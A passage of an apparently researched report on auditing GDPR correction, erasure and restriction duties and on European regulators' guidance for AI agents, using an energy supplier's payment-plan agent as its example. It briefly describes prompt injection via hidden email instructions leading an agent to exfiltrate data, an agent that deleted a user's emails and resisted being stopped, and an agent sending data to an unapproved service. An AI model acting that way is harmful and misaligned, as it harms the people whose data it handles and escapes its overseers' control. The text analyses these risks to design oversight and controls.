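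## What makes a requirement checkable, and what have audits found?

The SDM handbook describes each generic measure in a line or two, so an auditor has a lot to fill in. The modules are more detailed. The DSK's *Baustein 61 „Berichtigen“* (2020), which covers correcting data, is eleven pages long and has applied since 6 October 2020. It contains 41 numbered measures: six for data, twelve for technical systems and 23 for processes.

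Each measure keeps its number, because the DSK crosses out a withdrawn measure instead of deleting it. M61.D01, for example, will remain the first data measure in module 61. An auditor can therefore compare this year's findings at the energy supplier with those from five years ago. Letters beside each measure show its place in the plan-do-check-act cycle.

The DSK writes MUSS (must) and SOLLTE (should) in capitals, as is common in technical standards. Some of the MUSTs repeat GDPR duties, such as responding to a request within a month. Others express the authorities' own view of what a system needs, such as a data model that allows corrections. A supplier that responds late has broken the law, but one with an unusual data model might still show that it corrects data just as well.

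The DSK does not use the capitals consistently. It says controllers must document every correction, but writes "müssen" in lower case and does not explain whether that makes the requirement weaker. The summary list at the end of the module omits both words, so an auditor who works only from the list can't tell which measures are compulsory.

The module is clearer about disputed facts. If the energy customer can prove that she owes nothing, the supplier must correct the entry. If the supplier can prove the arrears, she has no claim to a correction. If neither can prove their case, the supplier must keep the entry restricted, so it cannot go on using the entry just because she has lost her receipts. Normally, a restriction lasts only while the controller checks whether the data are accurate.

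### Four measures at the energy supplier

Measure D01 requires a data model in which the controller can correct single fields, records "or" groups of data. Read loosely, the "or" would allow a supplier to support correction of whole records only. This is probably the intended reading, because measure D06 adds single-field correction as an extra for high-risk processing. But D06 is only a SHOULD, so on this reading the DSK never strictly requires single-field correction, even where the risk is high.

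An auditor can test the ability in a few minutes on a dummy account by changing the arrears field and comparing the record before and after. Measure S03 requires systems to leave the remaining data intact. The test can fail if the supplier digitally signs whole records, since changing one field then invalidates the signature for the entire record. The test is also harder if the false statement is inside a free-text note, as it may be in the agent's memory.

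Restoring a backup can undo a correction. Suppose the supplier corrects the customer's record on Monday, the database fails on Thursday, and staff restore Sunday's backup. Her record then wrongly shows her in arrears again. Measure D02 requires the controller to prevent this, and S10 requires restore systems that let the controller reapply earlier corrections. The DSK accepts that correcting a backup takes much longer than correcting live data, so the backup may stay wrong for a while as long as the error cannot come back into use.

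This works only if the supplier keeps a list of corrections where a restore will not overwrite it. An auditor would ask for that list and for the register of copies and their dates (P07). A better test is to restore an old backup to a separate system and look up an entry that the supplier corrected after the backup was made. For high-risk processing, the DSK also wants unscheduled correction runs, in which staff load a backup, correct it and save it again even though nothing has failed (P22). These runs must be more frequent when the risk is higher, but the DSK gives no figure.

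Unlike the handbook, the module has a separate measure for telling recipients about a correction (P17). To do this, the controller normally has to be able to trace what it disclosed and to whom (S09 and P09). The DSK recommends logging every kind of disclosure and keeping the logs as long as the data. It also recommends telling whoever supplied the false data (P18), which the GDPR does not expressly require.

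At the energy supplier, an auditor could pick a corrected entry, find its recipients in the log and ask to see the message sent to each of them. This check covers only the disclosures that the supplier logged. To find unlogged ones, the auditor has to start from the recipients' records, for example by taking ten referrals from the collection agency's files and looking for them in the supplier's log. Any that the agent sent by ordinary email may well be missing from the log.

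The controller must have a process for monitoring deadlines (P10) and should have a system to support it, such as a ticket system with timestamps (S05 and S06). An auditor would sample tickets and compare when each request arrived, when the supplier responded and when the database changed. The response and the database change can be far apart in time. The supplier has at most a month to respond, but it must make the correction without avoidable delay.

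The arrival time is easy to get wrong. A controller must accept requests in any form, on any channel where people can reach it (P12). The month therefore starts when the customer's email reaches the agent, even if no clerk opens a ticket until a week later. A controller must also correct errors it learns about from someone else, such as the collection agency, even if the customer never makes a request. A ticket system that records only customers' requests would miss these cases.

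High risk also brings stricter identity checks. The DSK recommends that controllers offer identification with the German electronic identity card, use a channel with two-factor authentication or, in suitable cases, ask for a notarised signature. These checks make it harder for a stranger to alter the customer's record, but they would also make it harder for her to correct it if the supplier required a notarised signature before removing false arrears that its own agent had generated.

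### Erasure and restriction

The DSK's *Baustein 60 „Löschen und Vernichten“* (deletion and destruction), in the version that took effect on 2 September 2020, has 26 measures. It is most helpful in listing what does not count as deletion, such as quick-formatting a disk, forbidding staff to look at the data, or promising not to use the data any more. Deletion is complete only when neither the controller nor a processor holds a copy. By that standard, an energy supplier that merely instructs its agent to ignore a customer's old notes has not deleted them.

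As with corrections, the controller has to repeat a deletion after restoring a backup (S10). It must log deletions so that it can prove them, but the log must not contain the deleted data (S05 and S06). These requirements conflict slightly, because the supplier has to know what it deleted to repeat the deletion. It probably needs to keep at least a customer number and the name of the field.

The DSK also wants someone to be able to pause automated deletion at any time (P06). Such a pause is an intervention in the ordinary sense, and is useful if a customer needs old bills as evidence. But the summary list describes P06 only as a process for automated deletion, so an auditor working from the list would miss the requirement for a pause.

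For shredding personal data, the DSK considers security level 4 or higher suitable, on the seven-level scale of the industrial standard DIN 66399. An auditor can check a shredder's level on its label. The DSK offers no comparable grade for electronic records and refers readers to the BSI for details.

The DSK's *Baustein 62 „Einschränken der Verarbeitung“* (2020), on restricting processing, has 37 measures. The controller must be able to flag single fields, records or groups of data (D01), and the flag must survive a backup and restore (D08). Systems must recognise flagged data before any automated processing begins (S01), and ordinary searches must not find them (S02). The controller must tell the person who requested the restriction before lifting it (P17). Staff must take restricted documents out of paper files, not just stamp them as restricted.

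S01 and S02 are probably the most useful measures in the three modules for auditing an agent, because an auditor could test them without relying on anyone's description of the system. The auditor could flag the arrears on a test account, email the agent to ask for a payment plan, and then check whether the flagged entry appears in the material the agent retrieved.

The module's main weakness is that it keeps the GDPR's one-month limit for dealing with requests and sets no shorter deadline for placing the flag, so the agent could still refer the customer before anyone blocks the entry.

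### The form of a checkable requirement

Taken together, the modules supply nearly all the parts that a checkable requirement needs. A vague version of a supplier's duty might read: "Customers can have inaccurate data corrected at any time." A more precise one, for the period while the supplier checks a complaint, could read:

"When a customer disputes an entry through any channel, the billing team must block the entry within one hour in the billing system, the agent's notes and any queued referral. The team must also log the times of the complaint and the block. An auditor tests this by disputing an entry on a test account and checking an hour later whether the agent can still use it."

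| Part | In the modules | In the precise sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Roles for checking, ordering and making a correction, and the processor's duties by contract | The billing team |
| Trigger | A request in any form, or knowledge of the error from another source | A customer disputes an entry |
| Action | Correct, delete, restrict or notify | Block the entry |
| Objects covered | Live data, copies and backups | Billing system, agent's notes, queued referrals |
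| Time limit | Without undue delay, and a month at most to respond | One hour |
| Evidence | Records of corrections, deletions and disclosures | Two logged times |
| Test | A letter marking measures for the check phase | A disputed entry on a test account |

The modules mostly lack tests. The DSK marks many measures with a C for "check" but does not describe how to carry out the check. Auditors have to devise their own tests, so two auditors could reasonably reach different results on the same system.

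A supplier that takes thirty days to look at a complaint could claim to satisfy the vague sentence but would fail the precise one. Somebody still has to choose and defend the one-hour figure, and a supplier that gets most of its complaints at weekends could fairly object to it.

Precision also makes gaps easier to exploit. The sentence omits the spreadsheet that a clerk exported last month, so a supplier could pass the test while the agent still reads the arrears there. Covering every location in the supplier's register of copies would be safer, provided that the auditor also checks the register, but it would make the sentence longer and the audit slower.

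### What controllers told the authorities

Data protection authorities have twice run joint checks on how controllers handle people's requests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's authorities work together, coordinated the checks and published the results in *Implementation of the right of access by controllers* (2025) and *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026).

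| | Right of access, 2024 | Right to erasure, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities taking part | 30 | 32 |
| Controllers contacted | 13,893 | 7,943 |
| Controllers that answered | 1,185 | 764 |
| Authorities with formal investigations | 11 | 9 |
| Controllers reporting few requests | About 74% had ten or fewer in 2023 | About 70% had fewer than ten a year |
| Authorities' overall rating | Twelve said high or very high, seven said average | Almost two thirds said average |

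The most basic failure was the lack of an internal procedure for handling requests. In the erasure check, seventeen authorities raised concerns about controllers whose procedure was missing, incomplete or rarely reviewed. Small organisations that receive hardly any requests were the least likely to have one. The GDPR does not explicitly require a written procedure, but without one the outcome of a request can depend on which employee receives it.

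Many controllers also did not know where their data were. In the access check, the EDPB reported that some searched only their most-used databases or sent a standard set of data without looking for more. Some left out whole categories, such as internal messages or backups. In the erasure check, one controller believed that personal data in emails were out of scope by default. The energy supplier could easily miss the agent's notes in the same way.

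In the erasure check, half of the authorities that responded raised concerns about backups. Many controllers had no specific way of handling erasure requests for data in backups and waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one. The DSK tolerates waiting in some cases, but only if the controller deletes the data again after a restore. The EDPB lists module 60 among the existing guidance, so German controllers already had instructions to follow. One authority found controllers deleting data in stages over such long periods that it could hardly judge whether they had acted "without undue delay". The EDPB is considering guidance on what those words mean for backups.

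Other controllers only appeared to erase data. Some let people delete an account or an app but kept the data in their internal systems. Others said they had anonymised the data when they had only masked part of them or replaced names with codes. An auditor who checked only for a "delete" button would have passed these controllers, which is a good reason to require a test of whether the data were erased.

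According to the EDPB, some controllers also had trouble recognising access requests that did not mention the GDPR or that came through an unexpected channel. Many authorities were surprised at how few requests controllers reported, especially since the group included a few large organisations and some about which people had already complained. The EDPB thinks controllers probably underreported. A deadline monitor is of little use for unrecognised requests, because nobody opens a ticket for them.

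Some controllers created obstacles by insisting on a web form or demanding proof of identity for most or all requests. The EDPB says a controller should ask for more information only when it has reasonable doubts about the requester's identity. The DSK's stricter identity checks for high-risk data could create similar obstacles.

### How far can a questionnaire be trusted?

Most of this evidence is self-reported by controllers. In both checks, fewer than one in ten of the controllers contacted replied, mainly because a few authorities wrote to thousands of organisations and got very few replies. In the erasure check, four authorities had response rates between 0.6% and 14%, while others running similar fact-finding exercises reached at least 60%. The EDPB suggests possible reasons, including fear of an investigation and having no procedure for requests. If these reasons mattered, the controllers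 with the worst practice were among the least likely to reply, and the overall ratings are too favourable.

The samples are also hard to compare. Each authority chose its own controllers, some allowed anonymous answers, and only some asked for supporting documents. The ratings for access and erasure therefore cannot show whether controllers handle one better than the other.

The failures that controllers admitted are more believable than the successes they reported, because a controller has little reason to invent a missing procedure but has an incentive to describe an existing one generously. A few authorities had other evidence to compare the answers with. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, analysed complaints as well as conducting a survey, according to its *Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2025).

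A more direct method is to send requests and see what happens. Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann (2020), in *How do app vendors respond to subject access requests?*, sent access requests to the vendors of 225 mobile apps popular in Germany, in three rounds between 2015 and 2019. In each round, between 19% and 26% of vendors were unreachable or did not reply. Vendors fulfilled between 15% and 53% of the requests, depending on the round, and the rate fell between the GDPR's start in 2018 and the end of the study.

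These results look much worse than the authorities' ratings, although app vendors are not typical of all controllers and the study ended several years before the joint checks. The study also tested access, which is easier to judge from outside than correction. A customer whose supplier confirms that it has corrected her record cannot see whether the old entry remains in a backup or in the agent's notes.

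Neither joint check covered rectification or restriction, the two rights that the energy customer needs most urgently. The EDPB's other topics between 2022 and 2026 were cloud services, data protection officers and transparency. So there is little evidence on whether controllers follow modules 61 and 62, or whether those that do make fewer mistakes.

A controller can use the researchers' method and also inspect its own systems. Some controllers send their own staff fake requests to see whether they follow the procedure, which the EDPB considers good practice. The energy supplier could test its agent in the same way by adding false arrears to a test account, disputing them by email, and checking the billing system, the agent's notes and the referral queue. It could then restore last week's backup to a test system and repeat the checks there.

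## What have data protection authorities asked of AI systems and agents?

The modules on correction, erasure and restriction mostly concern databases, backups and paper files. The German authorities wrote separate documents about AI. A position paper from November 2019 (DSK, 2019) applies the protection goals to machine-learning systems, from design to everyday use. The DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu empfohlenen technischen und organisatorischen Maßnahmen bei der Entwicklung* (2025), published in June 2025, recommends technical and organisational measures for developing AI systems.

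Both texts are recommendations. The DSK stated this explicitly in *Empfehlungen für eine datenschutzkonforme Gestaltung von KI-Systemen* (2019), the resolution that accompanied the position paper. As in the modules, a "must" in these texts is binding only where it repeats a duty from the GDPR.

### What changed in Germany between 2019 and 2025

The DSK sorted the measures by phase of a system's life. It listed the following under intervenability:

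| Phase | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Design and data | Delete or correct raw data that are wrong or clearly discriminatory before using them for training | Define a process for people's rights and official orders, make personal data findable, and leave people time to object before training starts |
| Training and development | Decide by risk how far users can question outputs, and provide an easy way for a person to step in where decisions severely restrict people's rights | Build in functions for questioning outputs if Article 22 is likely to apply |
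| Introduction | Not a separate phase | Nothing beyond what applies to other IT systems |
| Operation | Hold risky actions until a person releases them, allow a stop or a fall-back, let people contest decisions, and provide functions for access, correction, erasure and restriction | Support human decisions, correct wrong outputs before further use, erase data from the model if necessary, and restrict data with filters |

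The most concrete measure from 2019 is a waiting state. If a decision leads to an action that poses a high risk to someone, the system must remain "pending" until a person releases or rejects the action. At the energy supplier, a referral to the collection agency would wait in a queue until a clerk released or rejected it. The DSK also wanted a tamper-proof log of each release or rejection, with the time and the person who decided. An auditor could compare the referrals that reached the agency with the releases in the log, and any referral without a release would be a failure.

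In the annex, the DSK went further, writing that AI systems may prepare high-risk decisions but not make them. The agent could then draft a refusal but not send it. The DSK did not define "high risk" for this purpose, so the supplier could avoid the waiting state by rating its referrals as harmless.

The DSK's 2019 paper also describes a stop as a drastic form of intervention that only authorised people should be able to carry out. Its annex requires the controller to be able to stop a component that may endanger people's rights or replace it with a fall-back. A fall-back makes a stop more realistic, because a supplier that can still answer customers without the agent will hesitate less to stop the agent.

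In 2019, the DSK wanted people affected by a decision to have mechanisms for contesting and correcting it, and wanted controllers to tell them about these. If possible, the controller should also disclose partial results and whether someone only just missed a threshold. For example, if the supplier told the energy customer that the agent had counted two months of arrears, she would know at once what was wrong.

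The DSK did not carry these measures over into the 2024 edition of its handbook, which still lacks a generic measure for automated decisions.

By 2025 the DSK was presenting the waiting state as one of several ways technology "can" help people make well-founded decisions. Another is a fixed minimum time before anyone can confirm an output, so that a clerk cannot approve forty referrals in a minute. Auditors could easily check this from timestamps. The DSK also suggested showing how uncertain an output is, or withholding outputs that are too uncertain.

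None of the 2025 passages on intervenability includes a specific stop or fall-back. The DSK still defines the goal as being able to intervene at any time. It also refers developers to the SDM's catalogue, which includes switching off single functions, but developers who read only the AI-specific measures will not find a stop.

In 2025 the DSK also moved the right to question an output to users and human reviewers. Its glossary notes that users need not be the people whom the data are about, so the clerk can question the refusal. The DSK mentions the customer mainly as someone who should be able to learn what human intervention is possible.

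This is probably partly because the 2025 guidance is mainly for manufacturers and developers, and the DSK has other guidance for organisations that deploy AI. The 2025 guidance also leaves out systems built on another company's model, whether the builder adapts the model or reaches it through an interface. The energy supplier probably uses such a system, so the guidance covers only some of its problems.

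The 2025 text is much stricter on correction and erasure. If a system's output contains a false statement about someone, that person can have it corrected, and the controller must make the correction before anyone processes the output further. For a chatbot, this might mean filtering an answer before it appears. But an agent bases its next step on its own outputs, often within seconds. Unless it pauses, it will have acted on the false arrears before anyone could correct them.

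Erasure can extend to the model itself. The DSK generally assumes that a model contains a piece of information if it was in the training data and has appeared in an output. The developer must then train a new model without the data or make the existing one "unlearn" them, and prove that this worked. Filters that block the information are acceptable in the meantime but do not count as erasure. They can be enough for restriction, which allows the data to stay in place as long as the system blocks their use.

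For high-risk systems, the DSK may expect methods that are still at the research stage. It adds that even these may not reduce the risk enough, and that the balance of interests could then weigh against running the system.

### What kind of guidance exists on agents?

Authorities elsewhere have started to write about agents specifically. The Spanish authority (AEPD) published the most detailed guidelines discussed here, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). The AEPD describes them as an introduction and lists measures that controllers could adopt. It warns against accumulating measures without evidence that they work, which it calls "checkbox security".

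The British authority, the ICO, is more tentative. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its report on agentic AI, mostly describes problems the ICO expects to grow over time. The ICO intends to set out what it expects of organisations in a code of practice on AI and automated decision-making.

The CNIL, the French data protection authority, hosts CIANum's July 2026 note on its website, but CIANum cannot enforce anything. Most of the note's technical proposals begin with "could" or "it may be useful". On 5 August 2026, the CNIL published its own advice on agents, which the privacy software company TrustArc (2026) lists as non-binding.

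CIANum suggested that the EDPB work next on recommendations for those who develop or deploy agents. The EDPB and the European Commission were already drafting guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact, and CIANum expected these guidelines by the end of 2026.

Any such text will first have to settle what it applies to. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), written for the CNIL's innovation laboratory, notes that the term "AI agent" has no universally accepted definition and that an OECD report found around ten proposals. A supplier could argue that its payment plan software is an ordinary workflow with a language model attached rather than an agent. Requirements based on what a system can do, such as reading outside messages or sending data to third parties, would avoid much of this argument.

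### Stopping and failing safely

CIANum makes the most direct proposal for stopping agents, a kill switch that can interrupt an agent's process at any time if the agent behaves unexpectedly or someone identifies a risk. It cites an employee of a large technology company whose agent deleted many of her work emails and who had trouble stopping it remotely. A switch that the user controls could have helped her, but it doesn't help the energy customer, who is not the agent's user.

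The AEPD's measures include circuit breakers and hard limits on the number of steps an agent can take. Such limits do not depend on anyone noticing a problem, which helps when an agent runs overnight. They would help the energy customer less, because her wrongful referral may take the agent only three or four steps, the same as a correct one.

The ICO concentrates on what the organisation permits in advance. For example, an agent could be allowed to spend up to a set amount and need permission to spend more. The ICO describes features that let a person watch the agent work, but it doubts that organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents effectively, and thinks they may need to use other agents as supervisors. A separate monitoring system could read the logs and intervene when necessary. The ICO does not explain what such a system would be allowed to stop, or who would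 check it.

The AEPD also wants processing to fail safely. It argues that errors become more likely as systems become more complex, until an organisation has to assume that they will happen. It therefore asks organisations to design the processing, adapt their systems and prepare plans so that a failure does as little harm as possible. The AEPD distinguishes this from security, since an agent can fail without being attacked. For example, it might send a badly worded query to a database, receive incomplete data, treat the data as complete and then carry out the wrong task.

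This principle is sensible but loose as a requirement, because it does not specify the state an agent should end up in. For a payment plan, the supplier could decide that when a billing record is missing or contradictory, the agent makes no refusals or referrals and passes the case to a clerk. An auditor could test this by disconnecting the billing database in a test system and sending a request.

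Stopping everything is not always safe. The AEPD points out that losing a single outside provider can set off a chain of failures that halts critical operations. If the agent also handled reports of power cuts, a complete stop would leave customers worse off. The DSK's 2019 fall-back addresses this better than a kill switch alone.

### Correcting and erasing what an agent remembers

The AEPD requires designers to build an agent's memory from the start so that it can support people's rights, including access, correction, erasure, restriction and objection. Memory here means both the working memory the agent uses for its tasks and the logs of what it did. Outside services may hold further copies of the data in their own logs or in their own agents' memories.

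How hard it is to make a correction depends on how the supplier organises the memory. The AEPD describes two extremes: a single store from which the agent determines what to use, and a memory that the controller divides by purpose, case and user. If the memory is divided, a clerk could open the energy customer's case and find the false note. In a single store, the clerk would have to search the notes on every customer, and might miss a summary that mentions the arrears without naming her.

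CIANum proposes giving each agent a separate memory with limited size and automatic expiry. It also suggests comparing memories to find contradictions between agents. Expiry would eventually remove the false arrears, but probably only after the referral. Comparison would help if one agent had the correct balance, but it would not reveal a mistake that all the agents had copied.

The ICO is more worried about tracing an error to its source. In its example, a lettings company uses an AI agent to judge whether a prospective tenant is reliable. A future agent might collect information from a vast number of sources and add its own inferences, making it very hard for the company to find the original error or undo its effects. The ICO says the remedy could range from resetting a few preferences to more fundamental repairs to a model.

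The ICO also mentions agents that exist only for one task and then disappear. Its main concern is that data protection officers could lose track of them, but their short life also affects correction. By the time the customer complains, the agent may no longer exist, and only its results in other systems would be left to correct.

Logs could help here. CIANum wants users to see which data, agents and outside services a task involved, and in what order. The AEPD agrees that logs make actions traceable, but warns that they can lead to excessive surveillance or leak personal data. It adds that a language model used for several purposes can collect records about the same people from each use. A supplier that logs everything to correct errors will therefore have more to search and delete when someone asks for their data to be erased.

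### Approving and contesting

The authorities agree most closely on human approval. CIANum suggests grading the actions an agent can take on each connected service by risk, based on whether they read, change, delete or send data and how sensitive the data are. A person would have to approve the riskiest actions before the agent takes them. For the energy supplier, looking up a meter reading would rank low, while sending financial data to a collection agency would rank near the top.

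The AEPD treats an agent's degree of autonomy as the controller's decision. The agent can propose actions for a person to carry out, work together with a person, act after consultation or approval, or act while a person watches. A supplier could therefore choose a different degree for each task, and an auditor could ask why the supplier let the agent refer debts on its own.

CIANum and the DSK disagree about who gives the approval. CIANum would let the user choose which actions need it, whereas the DSK expects a reviewer inside the organisation to give it. Neither arrangement gives the energy customer a say, and the customer would learn of the referral only afterwards.

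The AEPD also wants designers to make certain actions reversible. It raises this for automated actions that Article 22 does not cover, such as emailing someone's data to the wrong recipient. This fills a gap, because people have no right under Article 22 to contest such actions, however much damage they do. But an email is hard to reverse, because the recipient can't be made to forget what they have read.

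The ICO points out that UK law gives people the right to contest decisions with legal or similarly significant effects and to ask for a human to intervene. It tells organisations to consider how they would make both possible in practice, but leaves the method to them.

A reviewer checking a refusal would want to run the case again. The DSK wrote in 2025 that where AI supports a decision, the parts of the output that matter must be deterministic and reproducible, so that the same input gives the same result. Agents make this difficult. The AEPD notes that a small delay in a reply from another service can send an agent down a different path, although it attributes this to poor control of the system and does not think it inevitable. If the energy supplier reruns the request and the agent now grants the plan, the reviewer learns that the refusal was unstable but still doesn't know what caused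 it.

### The rule of 2

The AEPD gives one test that an organisation can apply before it switches an agent on. The "rule of 2" comes from browser security, where it dates from 2021, and several authors, including some at Meta, have adapted it to agents. It concerns three abilities:

1. The agent processes information that nobody has checked, such as incoming emails.
2. It can reach sensitive information.
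3. It can act automatically.

An agent may have two of these abilities under certain conditions, but all three only with human supervision. Otherwise, someone could hide instructions in an email, and the agent could follow them, collect confidential data and send it out. This attack fails if any one of the steps is impossible.

| Abilities | Condition set by the AEPD | A version for the energy supplier |
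|---|---|---|
| Unchecked input and sensitive data | No automatic action that has an effect without human supervision | The agent reads emails and bills, and a clerk approves every refusal and referral |
| Sensitive data and automatic action | Guarantees that the information is intact and secure | The agent works from verified billing data and never sees emails |
| Unchecked input and automatic action | No access to sensitive or personal data | The agent answers anonymous questions about tariffs on the website |

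The supplier's agent has all three abilities, so under the rule the supplier should not run it in its present form. Since an agent that handles payment plans needs both the email and the bill, the practical solution is to have a person approve its actions.

The AEPD interprets "action" broadly. In its example of an agent that answers emails, the actions include changing the agent's own long-term memory. On this reading, a clerk would also have to supervise the notes that the supplier's agent writes about customers. That would be tedious, but the clerk might have caught the false arrears before the agent used them.

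The rule is attractive because it is short and an auditor can check much of it from a list of the agent's permissions. It is less clear what counts as sensitive information or as enough supervision. A supplier could claim to comply by having one employee glance at a screen of referrals each evening.

The AEPD calls the rule a minimum, aimed at cybersecurity. Data protection also requires that information be complete, up to date and free of bias, and that the agent use no more of it than necessary. If the supplier ran a nightly agent that read only internal records and referred debts automatically, the agent might meet the rule because no outsider could tamper with the records. But if a record already contained a false entry, the agent would still refer the wrong customer to debt collectors.

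### Where the texts agree and differ

| Text | Status | Stopping | Correcting and erasing | Approving and contesting | Time limit or test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSK, 2019 | Recommendation | Stop the component or use a fall-back | Functions for both must exist | A person releases risky actions; people can contest decisions | Action waits for release |
| DSK, 2025 | Recommendation, mainly for developers | General ability to intervene at any time | Correct outputs before further use; erase from the model if needed | Waiting state as an example; users and reviewers can question outputs | Proof that unlearning worked |
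| ICO | Early thinking | A monitoring system might intervene | Warns that errors will be hard to trace | Rights to contest and to human intervention | "Promptly" for corrections |
| AEPD | Guidelines with a choice of measures | Circuit breakers, step limits, plans for failure | Memory and logs designed for people's rights | Supervision under the rule of 2; some actions reversible | "Timely" reaction to requests; repeatable tests; audits of human supervision |
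| CIANum | Proposals by an advisory council | Kill switch | Separate memories that expire | Approval of critical actions | Stop "at any time" |

The authorities all hold that an organisation remains responsible for what its AI system does with personal data, and all see a role for people in serious decisions. They also broadly agree that developers have to prepare for correction and erasure when they design a system.

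The authorities differ most over when control should take effect. The ICO's examples mostly set limits in advance on what an agent may do, CIANum would let someone interrupt the agent while it runs, and the AEPD adds the ability to undo some actions afterwards. The energy supplier would be wise to have all three, because each fails in different cases. A limit on amounts would not have stopped the referral of a small debt, and a kill switch would have been used too late to prevent it.

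The texts set few time limits. The German, British and French ones give no figure for how quickly a stop must take effect or how soon an agent must stop using a disputed entry. The phrase "at any time", used by CIANum and in the SDM, does not limit how long a stop may take.

Tests of whether an intervention works are also rare. The DSK's condition for unlearning is one, though it concerns models more than agents. The AEPD recommends "golden tests", in which the controller runs a fixed set of cases, compares the results with known correct answers, and repeats the tests when the system changes. The AEPD does not apply them to interventions in particular, but a supplier easily could. For example, one case could be a disputed bill, where the correct result would be that no referral goes out.

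The most usable rules in these texts set an order of events instead of a deadline. A person must approve a risky action before the agent takes it, and someone must correct a false output before it goes any further. These rules work however fast the agent is, and nobody has to justify a time limit such as one hour. The software that runs the agent's tools can enforce the approval rule, for example by refusing to send a referral without a recorded approval. It can enforce the correction rule only if someone has already noticed that the output is false.

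## Who must be able to intervene, and which laws oblige them?

The software that runs an agent's tools can hold back a referral until someone approves it, but the energy supplier may not control that software. The supplier probably bought the agent from a software company, which rents the language model from a third firm. The agent also calls outside services, such as an email host and the collection agency's website. Each of these companies can stop or correct something, but the law doesn't always put the duty to intervene on the company that can intervene.

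Two laws assign most of the duties. The GDPR assigns them to controllers and processors. The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems somewhat like the way product safety law regulates machines. It divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. Here the software company is the provider and the energy supplier is the deployer.

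| Party | What it can stop or correct | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | Nothing directly | Has rights under the GDPR, mainly against the supplier |
| The employee supervising the agent | Whatever the supplier's permissions and the software allow | Acts for the supplier, which carries the duty |
| The energy supplier | Billing records, instructions, access keys, and the agent's notes if the software lets it | Controller and deployer |
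| The software company | The design of the stop function and the memory, for all its customers | Provider, and a processor if it handles customer data for the supplier |
| The model provider | Access to the model and its behaviour, but not the billing record | Must document general-purpose models, and is a processor if it handles customer data for the supplier |
| The tool services | Incoming requests and their own copies of the data | Processor or controller, depending on who decides how to use the data |
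| The authority | Nothing directly | Can order the companies to act |

The supplier has most of the duty to intervene but depends on others for some of the ability to do so. For example, if the software company never made the agent's notes editable, the supplier owes the customer a correction that its own staff cannot make.

Knowledge is just as unevenly spread. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how others will use them, while the organisations using them know the use but not the weaknesses. The software company might know that its agent sometimes misreads payment dates, but only the supplier knows that a misread date can lead to someone being referred to debt collectors.

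### How the GDPR assigns duties

The supplier remains responsible even if it lets the agent decide how to process data. Reed and colleagues argue that choosing such an agent is itself a decision about the purposes and means of processing. They report that the Dutch tax authority's automated scoring marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud. In its defence, the tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument.

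In practice, the responsibility is closer to due diligence than to an absolute duty. According to Reed and colleagues, regulators are often more lenient with organisations that followed official guidance, and find it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure. This leniency may save the supplier from a fine, but the supplier still has to correct the customer's record.

The GDPR requires a contract between a controller and any processor it uses, such as the software company. Under the contract, the processor must follow the controller's documented instructions, help it respond to people's requests and bring in other processors only with its authorisation. The supplier, as controller, can use this contract to get abilities it lacks. For example, it could require the software company to delete a note from the agent's memory within an hour of being told to, and to prove that it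 did.

Whether the supplier gets such terms depends partly on its bargaining power. According to Reed and colleagues, the UK's financial regulator requires firms that outsource work to secure their contractors' cooperation and access for auditors, which led contractors to offer financial firms special terms. Reed and colleagues expect AI companies to resist comparable promises about agents, whose actions are hard to predict. But a company can promise to delete a note on request without predicting what its agent will do, so the supplier should find that promise easier to get than a guarantee against mistakes.

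Two organisations that jointly decide why and how to process data are joint controllers. They must agree who handles which duties, and the person affected can exercise her rights against either. The law firm Bristows sees joint control as a possible solution for AI agents, because authorities and courts tend to treat whoever can best protect people as a controller. This is often the developer, who can change the product for everyone. Bristows adds, partly in jest, that joint control would avoid the need to decide who the controller is.

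Joint control would give the energy customer a second company to complain to, though each might refer her to the other. The case for joint control is weak if the software company only follows the supplier's instructions, but stronger if it also uses customers' emails to improve its product.

### Services chosen at run time, and private users

These roles depend on the controller knowing in advance who will handle the data. Suppose the customer writes in Turkish, and the agent finds a free translation service online and sends it her email. The supplier has now disclosed her money problems to a company it never chose and has no contract with. The supplier may not know this, in which case it cannot ask the service to delete anything.

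Bristows notes a similar difficulty with other duties that apply before processing starts, such as informing people and assessing risks, and concludes that organisations may have to limit what an agent can do. Reed and colleagues go further and argue that the controller has to restrict the agent's scope by technical means, because policies for reviewing its decisions are not enough. The energy supplier could do this with a list of approved services, enforced by the software that makes the calls. An auditor could then give a test agent an email in Turkish and check whether it contacts any service not on the list. The restriction would leave the agent with slightly fewer ways to complete its tasks, but the supplier would know where its customers' data had gone.

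Private users have fewer legal obligations. Suppose a neighbour uses a personal agent to organise a street party, and the agent notes that the energy customer cannot pay her bills. This probably falls under the GDPR's exemption for personal use, so she has no right to make the neighbour correct or delete the note. The AI Act does not help her either, because its amended text exempts people from deployers' obligations when they use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

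The GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for such processing. If one of them stores the neighbour's notes on its servers, she may have a claim against that company, although it could reasonably object that it only follows the neighbour's instructions. If the agent runs entirely on the neighbour's laptop, neither law gives her anyone to turn to.

### What the AI Act adds for high-risk systems

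The GDPR gave the customer no right to stop a running agent. Article 14 of the AI Act comes closer, because it requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

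The duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider may build a measure into the system or specify one for the deployer to carry out. The article sets no time limit for the halt and does not define a safe state. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) interprets the "appropriate and proportionate" qualification to mean that the provider's risk assessment largely determines whether a person must approve an action beforehand. A provider that underestimates the harm of a wrongful referral could therefore conclude that nobody needs to approve referrals beforehand.

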